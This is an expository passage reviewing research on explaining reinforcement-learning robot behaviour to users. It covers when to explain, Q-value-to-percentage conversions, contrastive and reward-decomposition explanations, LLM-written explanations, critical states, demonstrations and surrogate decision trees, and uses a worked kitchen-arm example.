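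An action explanation can help her if it contains the right fact. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and academics to read about a kitchen robot that did odd things. In one scenario, its owner asks it to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, and it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the action averaged 1.5, and those that gave the overall goal averaged 1.6. Those that gave the deciding circumstance, here that the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding things, averaged 4.4. A longer account of everything the robot believed averaged 3.9.

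This was a belief–desire–intention robot, so its program contained the circumstance that decided its action. For a robot trained by reinforcement learning, someone would have to extract that circumstance from the learned policy. Even a good explanation of an action covers only one event, so an owner who understands why the robot acted as it did with the dishwasher still hasn't learned whether to trust it with the wine glasses.

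A policy explanation suits a teacher looking for mistakes or a supervisor deciding whether a robot is ready for use. Retzlaff and colleagues note that a summary can oversimplify the policy and does not explain individual actions. It is least useful when the robot does something unusual, because a summary of normal behaviour probably leaves that out. A bystander who has to step out of the robot's way also has no time to read one.

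### When to explain

People mostly want explanations when something surprises them. In Wang and colleagues' survey, each point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If their regression used the ratings as given, the chance that someone wanted an explanation rose from about 42% with no surprise to 89% at the middle of the scale. Every scenario included an action that Wang and colleagues expected to surprise people, so 42% is probably too high for routine behaviour.

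*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) reports a study in which 186 people watched 16 videos of robots and rated ways the robot could respond, such as apologising or asking for help. The videos showed successes, errors, inabilities, uncertainty, suboptimal behaviour, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances, according to the study's data repository, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024). Explaining why was among the two top-rated responses in every situation except normal, successful behaviour.

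This seems to conflict with the low importance of why-questions in the later dataset. But most of the dataset's videos showed robots doing their chores successfully, the one situation where the earlier participants cared less about reasons. A designer could reasonably conclude that a robot should be ready to explain why it did something odd, and otherwise to provide a record of its actions.

The explanation people want also depends on what they have just seen. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup that was out of its reach. They wanted an explanation in all six versions. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they asked what it was trying to do, and if it did nothing, they asked what it had been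 doing before.

An explanation can also come before the failure. LeMasurier and colleagues showed 186 people videos in which the screw-sorting robot either warned of a problem in advance, explained it afterwards, or said only that it could not complete its task. When the tray was out of reach, 81% of those who heard the warning identified the cause, compared with 39% who heard the later explanation and 33% who heard neither. Participants also rated the warning as better timed. However, the warning named the cause, while the later explanation named only the step that had failed, so timing may explain little of the difference in understanding. The robot could give warnings because programmers had added checks by hand to a written sequence of steps, and a learned policy does not come with such checks.

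What a user needs to know also depends on whether the robot is still learning. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend that explanations during training show the current policy and how the person's guidance has affected it, and that explanations once the robot is in use be quick, concise and unobtrusive. These recommendations come from a survey, not from tests, but they fit the decisions users make at each stage, since a teacher needs to see what her last correction changed and a co-worker needs to get on with her work.

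A robot that is still learning tries some actions at random to see what happens, so the true explanation for a left turn may be that the robot was experimenting. Because its policy keeps changing, each explanation and success rate should have a date. Users cannot see whether a robot is still learning, so someone should tell them.

Wang and colleagues propose a simple rule for when a robot should explain an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions its user expects next. It explains any action that is not on the list and then adds it, so it explains each surprise only once. The rule would work less well for a robot that is still learning, which might repeat a familiar sequence for a new reason. The rule also requires named actions, such as "open dishwasher", which a policy that outputs joint movements does not provide.

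### A specification for a kitchen arm

Suppose a robot arm puts groceries away in a family kitchen. Engineers trained its policy partly by reinforcement learning, and the policy no longer changes. Its record matches the one in Sheidlower and colleagues' study. It puts soup in the refrigerator four times out of five, but sometimes stops while holding the can. It puts the bottle of tea away one time in five, and sometimes reaches for the wrong object. The owner wants to leave the arm working while she is out, and her son cooks at the same counter.

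| | Owner | Son |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which groceries to leave to the arm | Whether to reach across the counter, and what to do if the arm stops |
| Information | Success rate for each item, with the commonest and worst failures | Which object the arm is going for, and whether it has stopped while holding something |
| Form | Statement of competence | A few words or a light |
| Timing | Before she assigns the task, and after every update | Before each reach, and within seconds of a stop |
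| Source | Tests in this kitchen | The arm's upcoming movements and its grip sensor |
| Leave out | Reasons for single movements | Success rates and summaries of the policy |

Five attempts per item are too few for the owner to decide. If the robot succeeded with the soup in 40 of 50 attempts, the plausible range for its success rate would narrow to between 66% and 90%. That would be enough to decide about soup, though not about crystal.

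The son needs little explanation when the arm stops while holding a can. "I'm stuck, please take this" is enough, because he would take the can whatever the cause. The other message, which announces the arm's target, is harder to get right. It has to be based on what the policy is about to do, because when this arm fails with the tea, it may be reaching for something else. Repeating the instruction the arm received would be easier, but the announcement would then be wrong just when he needed it.

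## Explaining a single action in words

A sensor detects when the kitchen arm has stopped, so the arm can report that it is stuck. But if the son asks why it reached for the tea first, the answer has to come from the policy, which contains only numbers. Most users don't know what a Q-value means, so Cruz and colleagues proposed giving the action's chance of success instead.

### Turning rewards into percentages

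Cruz and colleagues worked out three ways to get the percentage. The simplest is to count. During each training attempt the robot keeps a list of the actions it takes in each state, and if the attempt ends at the goal, every action on the list earns a mark. The chance of success for an action in a given state is then

P = Tₛ / Tₜ

where Tₜ is how often the robot has taken that action there, and Tₛ is how often it did so in an attempt that reached the goal. If the robot has gone through the right-hand door 40 times and reached the table in 28 of those attempts, P is 70%. Cruz and colleagues use the count as their benchmark because it comes straight from what happened. But the memory required grows with every attempt, and the count includes all the clumsy attempts from early training, so it lags behind what the robot can do now.

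The robot can also learn the percentage while it learns its Q-values. It keeps a second table and corrects it after each move:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

This is the rule for Q-values with two changes. It replaces the reward with φ, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and it has no discount factor, so a distant success counts in full. The second table doubles the memory needed, and a robot with a camera needs a second neural network. But designers can add any hints to the reward without distorting the percentage.

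The third method needs no extra memory, because it calculates the percentage from the Q-value itself:

P = ½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

R is the total reward for completing the task. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. Each step away from the reward multiplies the Q-value by the discount factor, so the ratio of Q to R shows roughly how many steps remain. Cruz and colleagues rescaled this number to behave like a probability. In the navigation task R is 1, so for a Q-value of 0.621 the logarithm of the ratio is about −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, or 89.7%.

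The formula can underestimate the chance of success when the goal is distant. Cruz and colleagues do not give the following arithmetic, but it shows how large the error can be. Suppose a robot is certain to succeed, and a final reward of 1 lies ten steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, its Q-value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the formula gives a 77% chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 98%. At 0.9, each additional step lowers the estimate by 2.3 percentage points, so it reaches zero when the goal is 44 steps away, even though the robot cannot fail. A robot that chooses a movement 50 times a second takes 44 steps in less than a second.

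In the six rooms the table is only a few steps away, so the fault makes little difference. The mean squared error between the formula's estimates and the counts was below 0.01 for every action from the first room, or a typical gap of 8 to 10 percentage points. When moves sometimes went astray, Cruz and colleagues multiplied the formula's result by the share of moves that went as intended. They knew that share because they had set it, but the owner of a real robot would have to estimate it.

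Only the formula was practical for the simulated arm that uses a camera to sort objects. After 300 attempts, the formula gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. Cruz and colleagues had no counts to check these figures against. The arm also gets a reward of 0.4 for each object it sorts correctly, so its Q-value could be fairly high even if it always got the last object wrong and never finished the task.

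### The trial with 228 people

In 2022 Cruz and colleagues tested the two wordings in an online survey. They recruited 228 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed 183 responses, excluding people who finished the twelve-minute survey in under five minutes. Participants saw a robot before and after a move in four scenarios, always in the same order: a grid drawn as an island, the simulated rooms, the sorting arm, and videos of a real Nao humanoid robot walking a copy of the rooms. For each of the two moves in a scenario, the survey randomly showed an answer with either Q-values or percentages. For example, in the simulated rooms the robot justified going right either by a Q-value of 0.621 or by an 89.7% chance of getting to the table. Participants rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

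| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | Q-value wording: mean (standard deviation) | Percentage wording: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 0–2 (84 people) | 1.94 (2.49) | 7.56 (2.80) |
| High, 8–10 (22 people) | 7.33 (2.06) | 8.36 (1.18) |

Cruz and colleagues compared each wording with the midpoint of the scale rather than with the other wording, but a gap of more than five points among 84 novices hardly needs a significance test. They also report that ratings of the percentages varied less than ratings of the Q-values. This holds for the whole sample, in which experts and novices disagreed about Q-values, but among the novices alone, ratings of the percentages varied slightly more.

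Q-values were a weak baseline. One answer in the island scenario gave a Q-value of −0.411 as the reason for going east, and almost any sentence in ordinary English might have scored better. The trial therefore shows that novices find percentages more useful than Q-values, but it doesn't show that percentages are a good explanation.

The survey also did not test whether anyone understood the robot better. Participants did not predict the robot's next move, decide whether to step in, or work with it. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not carry out the tasks, and explain that a longer survey would have meant fewer participants and less careful answers.

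The ratings also can't be used to tell whether the percentages were right. The survey paired a Q-value of 0.744 with 95.8%, but the formula gives 93.6%. For the arm, it paired 0.237 with 55.1%. If R is 3, the total reward for a perfect run in the earlier experiment, the formula gives 44.9%, and 55.1% is exactly 100% minus 44.9%. This may be a coincidence or a mistake, but participants could not have noticed it.

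### Why this and not that

A percentage shows how good an option is, but not what makes it good. If the robot went right because the left-hand route passes a staircase, the user can't learn that from "89.7%". To include the staircase, an explanation has to compare the route the robot took with the one it rejected.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it did not take some other road. One way to answer is to consider what would have happened on the other road. If the journey would have taken longer, the car took road A to save time. This is a *contrastive* explanation. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), it should give only the difference between the two cases, because two complete explanations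 are longer and less relevant.

Half of the answers in the 2022 trial were contrastive, meaning that they responded to questions such as "why did you not move to the right?" with the figures for both actions. Novices gave the percentage version of these answers an average rating of 7.88, compared with 7.25 for answers about a single action. Experts rated the contrastive answers lower, at 8.15 compared with 8.58. However, the two kinds of question concerned different moves, which could explain differences this small.

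A fuller explanation of why a program chose one action over another has to include causes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) describes a method that can explain why a program playing the strategy game StarCraft II built supply depots rather than barracks. The method traces a chain of causes from each action towards the program's goals, finds where the chains differ, and puts that difference into a sentence template. Cruz and colleagues object that engineers have to know the causal model of the task in advance. That requirement is reasonable for a game with published rules, but harder to meet for a robot working in a kitchen.

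Explaining why the robot rejected an action also requires an assumption about what it would have done next. A Q-value measures how well the robot would do if it took the rejected action once and then returned to its usual policy. But a user who asks why the robot did not go left may have a different route in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) lets the user propose an alternative policy, the *foil*, and compares its expected consequences with those of the learned policy, the *fact*.

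### Splitting the reward

*Reward decomposition* keeps apart the expected gains and losses that a Q-value adds together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, Iucci (2021) applied it to a simulated warehouse robot that adjusts its speed and direction to stay safe around people and obstacles. The reward has five parts, which depend on things like the distance to an obstacle and the robot's speed. A separate network learns to predict each part, and the robot takes the action with the highest total:

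Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₅(s, a)

To explain why the robot slowed down instead of carrying on, the system subtracts the values for carrying on from those for slowing down, part by part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down is better by 6 for distance and by 1 for direction, but worse by 4 for speed, so it is better by 3 overall. A *minimal sufficient explanation* gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here distance is enough, because 6 is more than 4, so the robot can say that it slowed down to keep its distance.

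Iucci concludes that the method built trust in the robot's choices and exposed weaknesses in its policy. The weaknesses matter to engineers, and the claim about trust also seems to be an engineer's judgement rather than a finding about warehouse workers.

Studies with lay people have used games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people watched a program play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the parts of the reward, some saw *saliency maps*, and others saw both or neither. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the picture that most affect the program's decision. People who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the program worked than those who did not. The benefit of the saliency maps was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

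*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports similar results for Pac-Man and for a simulated car on a motorway. Participants judged which parts of the reward mattered more to each program, and the bars improved their answers in both settings. Adding video highlights of the program's behaviour did not improve on the bars alone. But the bars show the answer to this question almost directly. One participant said the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills followed by eating power pills". Someone who can read this preference off a chart may still be unable to predict where Pac-Man will turn.

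Another approach is to show people what the rejected action would have led to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents a tool that does this and can add the reward bars, so that users also see the values behind the choice.

Decomposition works only if the reward has parts that mean something to a user, and a reward that is itself a trained network probably doesn't. Engineers also have to build the separate networks into the robot before training, so the method can't explain a robot that was trained without them.

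### Explanations from the robot's experience

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues wanted to keep the reasons without changing the policy. Their method, which Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, trains extra networks called *influence predictors* alongside the robot. Each predictor learns about a single source of reward or penalty, such as the goal or the stairs:

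U(s, a) = |r| + γ · max U(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from that source alone. This resembles the rule for Q-values, except that the bars around r turn penalties into positive numbers. The result therefore measures how strongly the stairs influence a position, whether for good or ill. The policy ignores these networks, so they cannot make the robot perform worse.

When a user asks why the robot went down instead of up, the system uses a simulator or a learned model of the surroundings to predict both routes to the end. It averages each influence along each route and fills in a template with the differences. In one example, the robot explains that it fears falling down the stairs if it goes up, and that going down "feels safer". Unlike a Q-value, this explanation is something the user could act on, for example by putting a gate across the stairs.

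The wording is stronger than the calculation justifies, though. Because the formula takes the maximum over the next actions, an influence measures how readily the robot could reach the stairs if it headed for them, not how likely it is to fall. A robot that passes the stairs safely every day could therefore still give fear as the reason for its detour.

To test these explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 81 people online. A red triangle in a grid world had to reach a green square while avoiding some of the coloured shapes, and participants predicted three times whether it would go up or down. The first time, the experimenters chose which shapes were dangerous only after each participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Participants then saw either an experiential explanation, a heatmap of the agent's values across the grid, the average Q-values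 of the two routes, or just the correct answer. The experimenters counted only the second and third predictions.

| What participants saw | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values | 66.7% |
| Heatmap | 63.2% |
| Correct answer only | 55.0% |

This is an objective measure, which the 2022 trial lacked, but with about 20 people per group, only the difference between the first row and the last was statistically significant. The percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people in the experiential group and 14 of 21 in the Q-value group, a difference of four people.

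The experiential explanation also named the dangerous objects ("dangerous blue obstacles"), which gave participants the information they needed for the next two predictions. A useful explanation should do that, but a fifth group told only that blue shapes are dangerous might have done just as well, which would mean that the comparison of routes added nothing.

Participants rated the experiential explanations highest on every question except the one about knowing when to trust the agent. One participant wanted to know what made the purple circles "feel safer" than the blue squares.

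Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the predictors matched the policy. Combined, the predictors picked the same action as the agent 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined them. The influences alone would therefore have pointed to a different choice for about a quarter of the agent's actions. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was fairly strong.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

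Templates produce stiff sentences and cannot answer follow-up questions. A language model can do better on both counts, but it must be given facts about the particular robot's policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, supply these facts in three steps. First, they record what the robot does in many situations and use the recordings to train a surrogate, a decision tree that reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Next, they follow the tree's path from the first question to the action being explained. Then they write out that path in plain text and give it to the language model GPT-4, with a description of the task and some examples.

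They tried this on a simulated rescue in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Suppose the engineer moves east. If the path checks only whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is probably searching the building and ignoring the rubble. If it checks for rubble, the engineer is probably on the way to clear some. The explanation should differ between these cases even though the move is the same.

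In one study, 32 people each compared explanations for ten moves. They found GPT-4's explanations more helpful than a template filled in from the same path, and did not prefer explanations written by a person to GPT-4's. Five other people could also question the model in a chat window. They found this helpful mainly when the agents did something odd, such as exploring every room before rescuing anyone, which fits the finding that people want explanations when something surprises them.

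These are self-reports, but *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that participants also predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with such explanations. The team tested the explanations' accuracy on behaviour from hand-written policies, so that they would know the true reason for each move. A decision tree probably imitates hand-written rules more easily than it imitates a neural network, so the explanations may be less accurate for a robot trained by reinforcement learning.

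Even with hand-written policies, the explanations were often wrong in their details. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) checked 20 explanations by hand for each kind of situation. When an agent that explores first was heading for a destination more than one move away, 90% of the explanations identified its strategy but only 25% named the destination correctly. A co-worker who relied on these explanations would know that the robot was exploring but would often expect it in the wrong room.

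Without the path, GPT-4 tended to answer as if the agent would do the sensible thing and deal with rubble and victims immediately. When a situation fitted either strategy, it never identified the strategy of the agent that explored first. This is a serious weakness because users mostly ask for an explanation when the robot has not done what seemed sensible, and a language model with too little information will tend to give a good reason for a bad action.

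A false statement can enter the explanation in two places. The tree may differ from the policy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its path contains only rules that the agent "may" have used. The language model may then add something that is not in the path. The path reduced these hallucinations, but Zhang and colleagues observed in their participant studies that lay people have trouble spotting those that remain. Better writing does not help people spot them, and may make a false explanation more convincing. A preference for the language model's version is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

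### Several explainers on one robot

Giving the language model less to write about can limit how much it invents. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation system for a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, doing household tasks in a studio apartment. Each of the robot's five software modules has its own explainer. For instance, a language model reads the navigation logs, while a causal model explains why an attempt to get help from a person failed. If a module has failed, a selector passes the user's question to that module's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer.

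Love and colleagues set up 20 situations, such as a blocked route or a person who refuses to help, and varied the robot's instructions and the user's questions to get 180 cases. They compared their system with one that gave all the logs to a single language model and another that ran all five explainers and had a language model combine the results.

| | Named the true cause | Contained a false statement | Accurate overall | Mean time |
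|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer, chosen by the selector | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five explainers combined | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Extra information was mostly harmful. For example, when the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger, the combined system gave the right reason but added a false one about a mistake in its plan. A user might then have rephrased her request when she only had to unplug the robot. The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases, though many of the situations were failures it could detect with a simple check.

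The recordings came from a real robot, but the evaluation had no participants. Three of the paper's co-authors judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them, and Love and colleagues leave user studies for later. The design also relies on a robot made of separate modules that log what they are doing. A single policy that turns camera images into joint movements has no such modules. If one of TIAGo's five modules were a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the selector could pass questions to it, but that module's explainer would still have to extract the reason from the network.

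## Showing how the robot behaves overall

Explanations of single actions won't tell the owner of the kitchen arm what to trust it with in situations that haven't come up yet. Even a week of watching the arm would show her mostly routine work, and might not include a hand on the counter or a jar at the edge of a shelf. A policy explanation should make that week of watching unnecessary. Engineers can pick out the few moments worth seeing, choose demonstrations that let her infer the arm's objectives, or write a short set of rules that approximates the policy.

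### Picking out the moments that matter

In many situations, a robot's next action hardly matters. A car on an empty motorway can drift slightly to either side, but a car following another must slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation like the second a *critical state* and propose showing users how the robot acts in such states.

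They find critical states with the robot's own Q-values. A state s is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The maximum is the Q-value of the best action, the mean is the average Q-value of all available actions, and t is a threshold the engineer chooses. The left-hand side is the estimated reward that the robot would lose, on average, by choosing an action at random.

Suppose a robot has four actions. In one state their Q-values are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The average is 9.85, so the gap between the highest Q-value and the average is 0.15, and the choice of action matters little. In another state the Q-values are 10, 2, 1 and −20. The average is −1.75 and the gap is 11.75, so a careless choice would lead to a much worse result. The highest Q-value is 10 in both states, so it does not show this difference by itself.

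The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers multiply every reward by 100, the best actions stay the same, but the gap in the harmless state rises from 0.15 to 15. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues instead ranked the states and kept the top 10%. Ranking solves the problem of scale, but it selects 10% of the states even for a robot that never faces an important choice.

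Using an average can also rank states oddly. Q-values of 10, 10, 10 and −20 have a gap of 7.5 between the highest value and the average, while 10, 2, 2 and 2 have a gap of 6, so the rule ranks a state with one disastrous action above a state with only one good action. A bystander might agree with that order, but a supervisor who wants to know whether the robot has learned its job might not.

Continuous movement makes the average over possible actions harder to calculate. The simulated car in Huang and colleagues' experiment had one control, the change in steering angle, which they divided into 200 possible actions. An arm with seven joints and 200 settings for each would have about 13 million billion actions. An engineer could average over a random sample of them, but most random arm movements are probably bad, so nearly every state might look critical.

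Huang and colleagues also describe a rule that needs no Q-values. It selects states in which the policy strongly favors a few actions over those in which it acts almost at random. This works for continuous movement, but only if training has encouraged the policy to act randomly wherever that does no harm. If the policy always picked the same action in each state, every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues found the Q-value rule more reliable in practice, because a policy can also learn to vary its commands in ways that have no effect.

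Critical states often resemble one another, so a user might see ten versions of the same near miss. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues ran each driving policy for 10,000 time steps, took the 1,000 most critical states, sorted them into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical one from each group.

They tested the result in an on-screen study with 60 Mechanical Turk workers and two motorway driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for only 3,000. The two crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Each participant saw either critical states, random states or a one-minute recording of both policies, and then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Only those who had seen critical states rated themselves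 significantly more likely to take over from the less trained policy. Their trust ratings also favoured the better trained policy, but most of the differences were not significant. The crash rates would hardly have helped anyone choose between the policies, so the critical states gave participants information that a statement of competence would have missed.

An earlier experiment with the video game Pong suggests that people can overlook gaps in a set of critical states. Huang and colleagues made up sets with different faults and showed them to 72 people in six groups. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the paddle making a wrong move, but not significantly when a set left out an important situation, such as a ball arriving from above. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

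Still, omissions are likely to be the most dangerous faults. A car that has not learned to stop for pedestrians outside crossings will assign similar Q-values to stopping and driving on, so no such pedestrian will appear among its critical states. The user has to notice that these pedestrians are missing, and even then she can't be sure the car has the fault, because it may have learned to stop for them and the engineer may have shown a different state from the same group.

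### Teaching by demonstration

Someone who sees a man walk around a puddle will probably expect him to walk around the next one too. She has inferred that he would rather walk further than get wet. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) looks for the smallest number of demonstrations that would teach a task to a program that learns this way. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons choose demonstrations for human learners.

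Their example is a delivery robot on a grid, which loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. The user knows that mud may matter, but not how much. In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch. Going straight through would have been better if mud cost less than two steps, so it must cost at least 2. In the next demonstration there are two patches, and going round them would take four extra steps. A user who has just seen the robot avoid mud may expect another detour, but the robot drives straight through. Mud therefore costs at most 4. (The direct route must cross only one of the two patches, because crossing both would cost 6 and the robot would go round.)

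Each demonstration rules out some rewards because the route shown must score at least as well as the route the user expected:

w · (μ_shown − μ_expected) ≥ 0

Here μ lists the number of mud patches a route crosses and the number of steps it takes, and w lists the reward for each. The first demonstration crosses one fewer patch than the expected route but takes two more steps, so −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. A step is worth −1, so the reward for mud is at most −2. The next demonstration crosses one more patch but takes four fewer steps, so w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0, and the reward for mud is at least −4.

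These two demonstrations settle every choice about a single patch, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. They do not settle every choice about mud. A user who knows only that a patch costs between 2 and 4 would put the cost of three patches between 6 and 12, and couldn't tell whether the robot would accept an eight-step detour to avoid them. (It would, because three patches cost it 9.)

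To choose demonstrations, Lee and colleagues' program keeps a set of rewards that the user might still think the robot is following. It samples from this set and works out which route a person with each belief would expect in every available layout. Then it shows the robot's actual route in the layout where that route rules out the most beliefs, and repeats this until no demonstration would rule out any more. Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's route only with routes that differ by a single initial action, such as stepping aside and then crossing the mud anyway, which few people would expect.

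Lee and colleagues tested the method online with 216 people and three grid worlds, including the delivery robot. They told participants which features affected the reward but not by how much. After five or seven demonstrations, participants had to draw the robot's best route in six new layouts. A layout counted as hard if few of the rewards that a person might still think possible would lead to the right route. Participants got 86% of the easy layouts right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, and were less confident about the harder layouts.

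By comparison, the new way of choosing demonstrations made little difference, with no significant effect overall. It raised the share of correct answers on hard layouts from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. Participants also found it more tiring. Gradually introducing the features of the reward had no significant effect at all, possibly because there were only three.

### Adding tests and mistakes

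A fixed series of demonstrations can move on before a learner has understood the last one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore puts short tests between the demonstrations. If the learner predicts the wrong route, the program shows the right one, gives another demonstration of the same point and tests them again.

The program also uses her answers to revise its estimate of what she believes. It stores many possible beliefs, each with a weight. A belief that conflicts with a demonstration loses weight but does not disappear at once, because she may have misunderstood what she saw. If she later predicts a four-step detour around a single patch of mud, beliefs in which the penalty for mud is more than 4 gain weight again.

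Lee and colleagues report that this method reduced participants' *regret* by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the difference in reward between the robot's best route and the route a participant predicted. Predicting the four-step detour gives a regret of 1, because the detour reduces the reward by 4 and the mud reduces it by 3. Regret is smaller for near misses, so a 43% reduction does not mean that people predicted 43% more routes correctly.

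Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned most when they could also request demonstrations themselves. A later article, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (2025), combines demonstrations with information about the reward.

In the May 2025 thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Rithika Narayan tried two techniques from school classrooms. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations of the taxi and skateboard robots, with practice questions in between. A control group of 14 only predicted the robot's route, another 13 also had to explain their predictions, and 12 saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. Narayan took the wrong routes from the most common errors in Lee and colleagues' data. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 took another 24 to 36 hours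 later.

The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in correct routes (p = 0.53 and 0.87) or in regret (p = 0.70 and 0.93). None of the study's six hypotheses held. Narayan still suggests that the two techniques help people remember a policy, because both groups that used them got more routes right on the later test, while the control group got fewer. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.59), and five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions never took the later test. The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Narayan estimates that it would have needed at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

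Participants did much better with the taxi than with the skateboard on the first test, which Narayan attributes to closer trade-offs between penalties in the skateboard world. So in both Narayan's study and Lee and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the difficulty of the robot's choices mattered more than how people learned about them.

Narayan's study gives some support to the idea that people learn by inferring rewards. Of the 25 participants who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and trade-offs. One, for example, decided that a detour to a green shape was "not worth it". These 15 also tended to predict the robot's routes better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. But coloured shapes on a grid leave people little else to reason about, so they may reason differently about a robot in a kitchen.

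### When the robot has no tidy reward

All of these lessons assume that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the user knows what those features are, and that the robot always takes the best route. A robot with a deep policy may break all three assumptions. Its reward may be a trained network with no features that anyone can list, and training may have left it with habits that earn no reward.

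Suppose the kitchen arm always reaches around the left side of a jar, only because it happened to learn that way. A user who assumes there is a good reason for this might conclude that the arm avoids the right side of the counter, and so predict its other movements wrongly. The problem is worse where the arm performs badly. It fails with the tea four times out of five, so a lesson based on the best possible movements would mislead its owner about how it usually behaves.

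Engineers could record demonstrations from the real policy instead of calculating the best ones. Some of those recordings might contradict one another, because no single set of rewards would explain them all. The user would also have to plan the robot's movements from the rewards she inferred, which is feasible for a taxi on a grid of twelve squares but much harder for an arm with seven joints.

### Training a tree on the policy's choices

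A surrogate needs no assumptions about rewards, because it imitates what the robot does. It is usually a decision tree, which Zhang and colleagues also used for their simulated rescuers.

To build a surrogate tree, an engineer runs the finished policy and records each situation with the action the robot chose. A program then tries questions about the situations and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It divides the recordings by answer and repeats the search within each part. It stops when every part contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit.

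In an invented example, the kitchen arm reached for something in 60 of 100 moments and waited in the other 40. The program might test whether the object is on the left. If the arm reached in 30 of the 50 cases on each side, this test doesn't help predict what the arm will do. Now suppose that someone's hand was within 30 centimetres in 38 cases, and the arm waited in 36 of them. In the other 62 cases, it reached 58 times. A tree that tests only whether a hand is that close gives the right action for 94 of the 100 moments, and the arm's owner could remember that it waits if a hand is near and otherwise reaches.

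The six exceptions may be the moments she most needs to know about, especially the two in which the arm reached towards something while a hand was nearby. Adding questions to the tree could cover them, but it would soon be hard to read. A tree with three questions on every path can have eight endings, and one with ten can have 1,024.

The tree also gives an answer for situations that are not in the recordings. If no cat walked along the counter during the recordings, the tree would treat a cat as a case of "no hand nearby", whatever the policy would do.

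An engineer also has to supply features that users understand. The arm receives pictures made of thousands of numbers, and a question about the brightness of one pixel would not help them. If the engineer supplies "hand within 30 centimetres" but the network responds to skin colour, the tree may match most of the recordings and still give the wrong reason. The tree would then predict the wrong behaviour when someone wore an oven glove.

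In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) train the tree itself through reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Ordinary trees are difficult to train this way because a yes-or-no question cannot change gradually, so during training the researchers replace each question with a smooth score that can combine several features. Afterwards, they keep only the most heavily weighted feature at each fork and turn the score back into a yes-or-no question. The resulting tree controls the robot, so users can read the actual policy, although the conversion may change how well it performs.

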